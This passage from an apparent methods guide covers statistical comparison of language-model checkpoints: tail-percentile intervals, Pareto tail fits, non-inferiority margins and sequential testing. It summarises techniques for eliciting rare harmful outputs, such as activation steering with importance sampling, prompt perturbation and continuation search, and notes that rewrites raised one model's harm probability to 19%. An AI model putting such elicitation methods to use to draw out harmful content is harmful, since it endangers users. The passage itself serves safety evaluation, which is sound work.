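Fifty scores are too few to distinguish these cases well. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, which is 0.21 for ξ = 0.5 and 50 exceedances. A 95% interval for ξ would run from about 0.08 to 0.92. With σ held fixed, that puts p99.9 between 4.6σ and 39σ above the threshold. Errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller but still large.

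*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily this can mislead. It tested whether ξ separates models whose means and CVaRs are similar. A pilot ran a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, with and without noise in its inputs, and a classifier scored each completion for toxicity. Above the 95th percentile, the estimated ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and goodness-of-fit tests found no problem with either fit. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

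A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the formula describes the data, not whether the sample is large enough to estimate the formula's parameters. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself. The two confidence intervals also overlapped widely, a warning that an analyst relying on the fit test would have missed.

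Zhou calculates that each condition needs about 1,570 exceedances for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ. With a threshold at p95, that means 31,400 prompts per condition. The calculation assumes ξ is near zero. The requirement grows with (1 + ξ)², so at ξ = 0.9 it would be about 113,000 prompts.

In the larger run, all four models had a ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 above p95, which indicates a very heavy tail, even though the toxicity scores were probabilities and couldn't exceed 1. The fit test now rejected three of the four. Zhou then converted each probability s to log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which have no maximum. Above p99 on this scale, ξ was between −0.18 and 0.00 and all four fits passed. The tails were therefore light, and the earlier heavy tails had come from scores bunching up near 1.

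Changing the threshold can also create differences. On the log-odds scale, one pair of models seemed to differ by 0.14 above p97, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. No pair differed in this way at any of the other four thresholds, and the result failed Zhou's rule that ξ must stay stable between neighboring thresholds.

Zhou tested claims about the shape of the tail, not estimates of p99, and a fitted tail may still predict a moderately extreme percentile well. Latency logs with thousands of independent requests are the best candidates for tail fitting. A hundred whole-number severity scores are poorly suited to it because they have few values above the threshold, many ties and a fixed maximum.

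### Making rare responses less rare

If a response occurs once in 10,000 completions, 500 ordinary completions will miss it 95% of the time. Rare-event methods change how the responses are generated and then correct for the change.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on one prompt at a time. To make harmful responses more likely, they add a vector to the model's internal activations, then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If 50 of 500 sampled responses are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, the estimated probability of a harmful response to that prompt is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

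On 313 harmful requests, these estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities near 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The check is weakest for probabilities this low, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one harmful response. One harmful response in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800.

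The correction is right on average, but if the original model gives a kind of harmful response that the altered one almost never gives, most estimates will be too low and nothing in the sample will show it. The method also needs the model's weights, the probability of every sampled response and a reliable judge of harm.

The results show that single completions can mislead when comparing checkpoints. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave their most likely answer to each request, both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The most harmful of 25 rewrites of one question also raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator therefore can't infer much about a population of prompts from an accurate estimate for one, and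 still needs to test many.

Nested-threshold methods don't need access to model internals. RareTrap, by Eshra and colleagues, starts with up to 1,000 random prompts and finds the severity that the worst 10% of responses reach. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeps only the changes whose responses stay above that level, and finds the worst 10% again. Each step multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the target was 6,000. About 23% of the last group passed the target, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.23, or 2.3 in 10,000, after 3,700 evaluations.

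RareTrap requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses, but the probability it estimates is for an artificial population of prompts. It builds these prompts by using a second language model to convert random numbers into strings of tokens. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Two checkpoints can be compared if both are tested on the same artificial prompts, though the result may not hold for real users.

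Eshra and colleagues tested for overlong and repetitive output, not harm, and compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases. They warn that tied scores can bias the result. With harm scores, ties could stop the method altogether. If 99% of responses score zero, the cutoff for the worst 10% is also zero, so every response qualifies and the search has no direction to move in.

Neither method gives a guaranteed bound. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a guaranteed lower bound by searching the tree of possible continuations of a single prompt. Whenever the search finds a harmful response, it adds that response's exact probability to a running total. The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful response under the chosen sampling settings, even if the search performs badly. For one prompt to a small Llama model, ordinary sampling within the same token budget found nothing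 harmful and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%. The search raised the lower limit to about 4 in 10 million.

That proves the model can produce the response, but the probability could still be anything up to 5.2%. The search needs token probabilities and internal activations, and it assumes that once any part of a response is harmful, the response stays harmful. For several prompts, text counted as harmful if it contained an item from a short list. Lower bounds alone can't show that a candidate is worse than the baseline, because that requires an upper bound on the baseline.

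The next table compares the methods. Its last column is partly judgment, because a useful size depends on the change the evaluator wants to detect.

| Method | Target | Assumptions and access | Smallest useful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's or an unconditional exact test | Difference in the share above a threshold | Preset threshold, independent samples | About 100 responses per checkpoint, enough to detect 5 exceedances against 0 |
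| McNemar's test | The same difference on shared prompts | Preset threshold, independent prompts | Five prompts on which the checkpoints differ, all in one direction |
| CVaR with a paired bootstrap | Average of the worst 5% | Meaningful distances between scores, a tail that is not too heavy | Several hundred prompts; 901 left 11 of 55 model pairs unresolved |
| Generalized Pareto fit | Percentiles beyond the sample, or tail shape | Continuous scores on a suitable scale, a stable fit across thresholds | 500 exceedances by Zhou's minimum, or 10,000 prompts at p95 |
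| Importance sampling | Probability of harm on one prompt | Model weights, response probabilities, a judge | About 500 responses per prompt for 1 in 10,000 |
| Nested thresholds | Probability of extreme severity on artificial prompts | Prompt and response access, scores with few ties | 200 to 3,700 evaluations |
| Tree search | Guaranteed lower bound on harm for one prompt | Token probabilities, model internals, a test of harm | About 1,000 generated tokens |

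## From the interval to a decision about the checkpoint

A difference interval gives a range for Δ, the candidate's percentile minus the baseline's. The team's decision to release the checkpoint or hold it back depends on the interval's lower end L, its upper end U and the non-inferiority margin M, the largest worsening that the team agreed in advance to accept.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
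| Worse | L > 0 |
| Better | U < 0 |
| Within the margin | U < M |
| Unresolved | L ≤ 0 and U ≥ M |

A candidate can be worse and still within the margin. If its p99 latency has risen by between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds and the team accepts up to 0.5, the regression is real but tolerable. If the lower limit L is above zero and the margin M lies inside the interval, the candidate is worse, but the data don't show whether it is worse by more than the margin.

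### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Many release checks use only the first row of the table and ship the candidate unless it is significantly worse. A worse candidate is more likely to pass such a check when the team tests fewer prompts. By the earlier sample-size calculations, a candidate whose p90 has doubled would usually pass with 100 scores per checkpoint and a Pareto tail of index 2. With 40 prompts per checkpoint, every candidate would pass, because the confidence interval for the baseline's p90 would have no upper bound.

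Requiring U < M reverses the burden of proof. In Lehmann and Paromau's version of the test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the data have to reject it, so a small sample makes passing harder. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) uses similar rules to compare AI classifiers. Brom labels an interval "no difference detected" if it contains zero and supports no other verdict, and never treats that result as equivalence.

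The U < M rule can pass a worse checkpoint if the evaluation is too insensitive to detect the difference. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that a trial without assay sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority. In a safety evaluation, if the prompts are so mild that both checkpoints score zero on nearly all of them, the difference interval is [0, 0], which lies within any margin.

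Some drug trials include a placebo group to check their sensitivity. An evaluator could do something similar by running the same prompts on a third checkpoint that ought to do badly, such as one fine-tuned to stop refusing. If the comparison doesn't show that this checkpoint is worse than the baseline, a pass for the candidate means little.

### Fixing the margin before the run

Choosing M after seeing the interval does not affect the interval's coverage. Whenever the interval contains Δ, the statement "worse by less than M" is true for every M above U, regardless of when the team chose M. But it does undermine the decision, because the team can pass any checkpoint by setting M above U, for example by choosing a margin of 50 after seeing U = 48.

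A team should choose the margin by judging harm or delay, not by what the available sample size allows. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant loss, EMA considers it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" and says the sponsor should admit the limitation. Brom's margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy would be hard to justify under this standard, because Brom chose it as the smallest that a paired comparison on 2,000 items could show. Brom does advise users for whom errors have serious consequences to take a smaller margin. EMA also rejects widening the margin at the planning stage to allow for other advantages the new treatment may have. Likewise, a team that expects a faster candidate should keep its severity margin and weigh the speed separately.

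If the team trusts the grader to rank responses by severity but doesn't trust the size of the score differences, it can define the margin as a difference in the share of responses above a fixed score, rather than as a number of points.

Varying the margin can show whether a verdict depends on its exact value. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed models solve nearly as many programming tasks as larger files do. It used a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, and the verdicts in its main table stayed the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, but readers can see from it where the verdicts would start to change.

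*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models that call tools, reports that a reviewer suggested its margin of 7 percentage points after the researchers had seen the main outcomes. All five intervals fell inside the margin, even after the researchers widened them to 98% to allow for five claims. They still called the result exploratory, because nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible. Widening the intervals corrects for making five claims but not for choosing the margin late.

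Some checks compare the margin with the estimate instead of the interval. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression-testing AI agents, declares a regression only if the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest effect that matters. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time, so the check misses about half of these regressions no matter how many runs the team does. Comparing L with zero and U with M avoids this problem.

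### A severity comparison that stays unresolved

Suppose both checkpoints answer the same 100 distinct prompts, which the evaluator drew at random from a larger pool, with one completion each. A grader scores severity from 0 to 100. Before the run, the team fixed a margin of 10 points at both p90 and p95. These are the invented scores from rank 82 to rank 100:

Baseline: 30, 31, 33, 34, 36, 37, 39, 41, 43, 45, 48, 50, 53, 57, 60, 64, 70, 77, 86

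Candidate: 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 53, 56, 59, 63, 66, 70, 74, 79, 84, 90, 97

The sample p90, at rank 90, rose from 43 for the baseline to 53 for the candidate, and the sample p95, at rank 95, rose from 57 to 70. Every score in the candidate's list is higher than the baseline's score at the same rank. This looks like clear evidence that the candidate has a worse tail.

Because the checkpoints share prompts, each end of a one-sample interval can have at most a 1.25% chance of missing the true percentile. At p90, this gives ranks 83 and 97, as before. At p95, there is a 1.15% chance that 89 or fewer scores are at or below the true percentile and a 0.59% chance that all 100 are, so the ranks are 90 and 100.

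| | p90 | p95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 83 and 97 | 90 and 100 |
| Baseline interval | 31 to 64 | 43 to 86 |
| Candidate interval | 36 to 79 | 53 to 97 |
| Coverage for each checkpoint | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Guaranteed coverage for the difference | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| L | 36 − 64 = −28 | 53 − 86 = −33 |
| U | 79 − 31 = 48 | 97 − 43 = 54 |
| Verdict | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The p90 may have fallen by 28 points or risen by 48, so the team can't report that the candidate regressed or that it is safe.

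The team could have predicted this from the baseline's scores alone. If the candidate had produced the same scores, the p90 interval would have run from −33 to 33, and the candidate would still have failed a 10-point margin. Near p90, the baseline's scores rise by about 2.25 points per percentage point of rank. At that spacing, a candidate with the same distribution needs roughly 900 prompts for a 50% chance of passing.

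More prompts are therefore the obvious next step, and the team could also use them to count responses above a preset severity.

### A latency regression that the data establish

Now suppose the team compares p99 latency. It draws 2,000 requests at random from a production log and sends 1,000 to each checkpoint, in random order and far enough apart that the requests don't queue behind each other. The margin is 1 second. For p99 with 1,000 independent scores, the number at or below the true percentile has a mean of 990 and a standard deviation of 3.1. Its tail probabilities determine the ranks:

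- It is 981 or less with probability 0.69% and 982 or less with probability 1.38%, so the lower rank is 982.
- It is 997 or more with probability 1.01% and 996 or more with probability 2.87%, so the upper rank is 997.

Each interval has 98.3% coverage, and the difference interval has at least 96.6%. These are the invented latencies in seconds, with some neighboring ranks that matter later:

| Rank | 978 | 980 | 981 | 982 | 990 | 997 | 998 | 999 |
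|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Candidate | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 17.2 |

The sample p99 rose from 3.6 to 7.4 seconds. The baseline's interval runs from 2.9 to 5.1 and the candidate's from 5.8 to 11.9, so

L = 5.8 − 5.1 = 0.7 and U = 11.9 − 2.9 = 9.0

The candidate is worse. Its true p99 is 0.7 to 9.0 seconds higher than the baseline's, or 1.14 to 4.1 times as high. The increase may be smaller than the 1-second margin, but the team can't claim that, because U is far above 1 second.

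L is above zero only if at least 19 of the 22 slowest requests in the pooled data come from the candidate. If the checkpoints had identical latency distributions, this would happen in about 0.04% of comparisons.

### Several percentiles and many checkpoints

The severity comparison looked at two percentiles, and each interval could miss. The guarantee that both intervals contain their true differences is only 93.0%. The Bonferroni correction restores 95% by dividing the allowed error by the number of comparisons. With k comparisons, each end of each checkpoint's interval may miss with probability at most 1.25%/k. The table shows the ranks this requires:

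| Comparisons | p90, n = 100 | p95, n = 100 | p99, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 and 97 | 90 and 100 | 982 and 997 |
| 2 | 82 and 98 | 89 and 100 | 981 and 998 |
| 5 | 81 and 98 | 88 and none | 980 and 999 |
| 10 | 80 and 99 | 87 and none | 979 and 999 |
| 20 | 79 and 99 | 87 and none | 978 and 999 |

In the tail, a difference of a few ranks can move an interval's endpoint enough to change the verdict. If the latency comparison had been one of two, L would have been 5.7 − 5.6 = 0.1 seconds, and the verdict would still be a regression. If it had been one of five, L would have been 5.5 − 6.8 = −1.3 seconds, and the verdict would be unresolved. With 100 prompts, the p95 interval has no upper end when there are three or more comparisons, because the chance that all 100 scores lie below the true p95 is 0.59%, more than the 0.42% allowed for three comparisons. An upper end requires at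 least 107 prompts for three comparisons and 144 for twenty.

The severity results remain unresolved with the corrected ranks, because the correction only widens intervals that were already unresolved. The corrected intervals run from −36 to 54 at p90 and from −36 to 56 at p95.

Bonferroni is often stricter than necessary because neighboring percentiles depend on many of the same scores. Wilcox and Rousselet (2024), in *A Quantile Shift Approach to Main Effects and Interactions*, simulated tests at nine percentiles from p10 to p90 in experiments with four groups. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 37% of the time, but the rate in the simulations was about half that. Part of the gap may be because the bootstrap tests were individually conservative. Hochberg's correction and the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction both kept the rate below 5%.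 Benjamini–Hochberg is designed to limit the share of false findings rather than the chance of any, so the evidence that it kept the rate below 5% here comes only from the simulations, which did not cover percentiles above p90.

Claims of safety need the same correction. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* applies a Holm correction, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni, across its non-inferiority tests at four model sizes. At two of those sizes, the adjusted p-values were 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

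A training run can produce many more comparisons. Suppose a team checks 20 checkpoints against one baseline at p99, with 1,000 requests each and no correction. In the worst case, the baseline's p99 is known almost exactly and each candidate's interval independently misses its true p99 1.7% of the time. The chance of at least one false verdict is then 29%, even if no candidate's p99 differs from the baseline's. If all the latency distributions are identical, that chance is below 2% because subtracting endpoints is so conservative, but the team can't know in advance which case applies.

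Correcting for the 21 one-sample intervals gives narrower intervals than correcting for the 210 differences between pairs of checkpoints. If all 21 intervals contain their true percentiles, then every true difference lies in its difference interval, by the same subtraction as before. Ranks 979 and 999 are enough for at least 95% confidence in all 210 differences, while a Bonferroni correction over 210 comparisons would require ranks 976 and 1,000.

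These 21 intervals also remain valid if the team picks the checkpoint with the lowest sample p99. That sample value is probably below the checkpoint's true p99, since it was the lowest partly by chance. The corrected interval accounts for this, but an uncorrected one does not. Instead of correcting the intervals, the team could retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh requests.

### A band for every percentile at once

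An evaluator may also look at the whole distribution and then report the percentile where the checkpoints differ most. Correcting for a single comparison is not enough in this case, because the evaluator chose the percentile after seeing the data. A simultaneous confidence band covers all percentiles together, so it remains valid for whichever percentile the evaluator picks.

The usual band comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let F be the true distribution function and Fₙ(y) the share of the n sampled scores at or below y. Then

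P(|Fₙ(y) − F(y)| > ε for some y) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to α gives ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)), which is 13.6 percentage points for one checkpoint with 100 scores and α = 5%. The interval for the quantile at level q runs from the sample quantile at q − ε to the one at q + ε. It starts at rank 82 for p95 and rank 86 for p99. Neither interval has an upper end, because q + ε is more than 100% in both cases. On the severity scale, the baseline's p95 could be anywhere from 30 to 100 (a width of 70 points) and its p99 anywhere from 36 to 100 (64 points).

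The band is so wide in the tail because ε is the same everywhere and has to be large enough for the median, where the share of scores varies more. With 100 scores, the share at or below the true median has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with only 1 point for the share at or below the true p99.

A comparison splits the allowed error equally between the two checkpoints, which raises ε to 14.8 points. Each checkpoint then needs 877 scores for an upper end at p95 and 21,911 at p99, compared with 86 and 437 if the evaluator chooses the percentile in advance. If only a few percentiles are of interest, Bonferroni needs far fewer scores than the band. The band suits large latency logs when nobody knows beforehand where a regression will appear.

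Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, use such bands at Netflix to compare a new software version with the old one on live traffic. They report a regression if the bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. They also let developers accept the new version once the data show that the two distribution functions differ by less than a tolerance. For a tolerance of 2 percentage points, their formula for a single analysis gives a sample size of about 88,000 observations per version. This tolerance applies to shares of requests, not to seconds, and is generous in the tail, where it would allow the share of requests slower than the old p99 to triple from 1% to 3%.

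### Looking at the results before the end

All the intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixes n and looks once. If someone recomputes the interval as scores arrive and stops when it excludes zero, each look is another chance of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues, who observed Netflix developers doing this with ordinary tests, simulated 100 comparisons of two identical distributions, testing after every new pair of values, up to 5,000 per group. Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs, while the team's sequential test gave none.

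If the team can plan its looks, Bonferroni also works here. Five looks at p99 use the row for five comparisons, so at 1,000 requests the ranks are 980 and 999. Each checkpoint should have at least 597 requests before the first look, because with fewer the interval has no upper endpoint at that confidence level.

For continuous monitoring, Howard and Ramdas construct intervals that contain the true quantile at every sample size simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α. They start from the same binomial count as the fixed-sample interval. As scores arrive, the count minus nq is a random walk whose steps average zero. An ordinary 95% interval allows the walk about two standard deviations, and a walk that continues long enough is certain to go further. Howard and Ramdas use a slightly faster-growing boundary, which the walk has probability at most α of ever crossing. In their closed-form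 version, the interval runs from the sample quantile at q − f to the one at q + f, where

f = 1.5 √(q(1 − q)ℓ) + 0.8 ℓ

ℓ = [1.4 ln ln(2.1n) + ln(10/α)] / n

For p90 with 1,000 scores and α = 5%, f is 4.7 percentage points and the interval runs from rank 853 to rank 948. The interval for a single look runs from rank 881 to rank 919, so allowing looks at any time makes the interval about two and a half times as wide in ranks. With 100 scores, the any-time interval for p90 has no upper end.

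To compare two checkpoints, the evaluator computes each interval with α = 2.5% and subtracts endpoints. At p99, each checkpoint needs about 3,300 requests before its interval has an upper end, compared with 437 for a single look. The evaluator would therefore have missed the latency regression above at 1,000 requests. Howard and Ramdas also give a version that is somewhat narrower at realistic sample sizes but needs numerical root-finding. They suggest tuning it to about the smallest sample at which the analyst wants a result. Both versions require independent scores.

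The Netflix system uses bands that hold for all percentiles at all times, which takes still more data. Under Lindon and colleagues' formula, each version needs about 82,000 observations before its band has an upper limit at p99. A streaming company can collect that many quickly. In one case, the system detected a rise in the delay before playback after about 65 seconds, while the earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. At 100 seconds, the 99% intervals for the rise were 11 to 255 milliseconds at the median and 51 to 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. A safety team with a few hundred graded responses has far less data and should plan to analyze it only once or a few times.

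### What to report

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. For a tail percentile, an interval alone is not enough. With n, the percentile and the ranks, a reader can recompute the coverage. The number of comparisons has to include those that the team ran and left out. Here is the full list, filled in for the latency comparison:

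| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt population | Requests drawn at random from the production log |
| Sample size | 1,000 requests per checkpoint, one response each, no timeouts |
| Percentile | p99, chosen before the run |
| Ranks | 982 and 997 for both checkpoints |
| Attained coverage | 98.3% for each checkpoint, at least 96.6% for the difference |
| Method | Order-statistic intervals with subtracted endpoints |
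| Dependence | Separate requests for each checkpoint, in random order, spaced to avoid queues |
| Margin | 1 second, fixed before the run |
| Comparisons made | One percentile, one candidate, one look |
| Result | p99 higher by 0.7 to 9.0 seconds; worse, and not shown to be within the margin |
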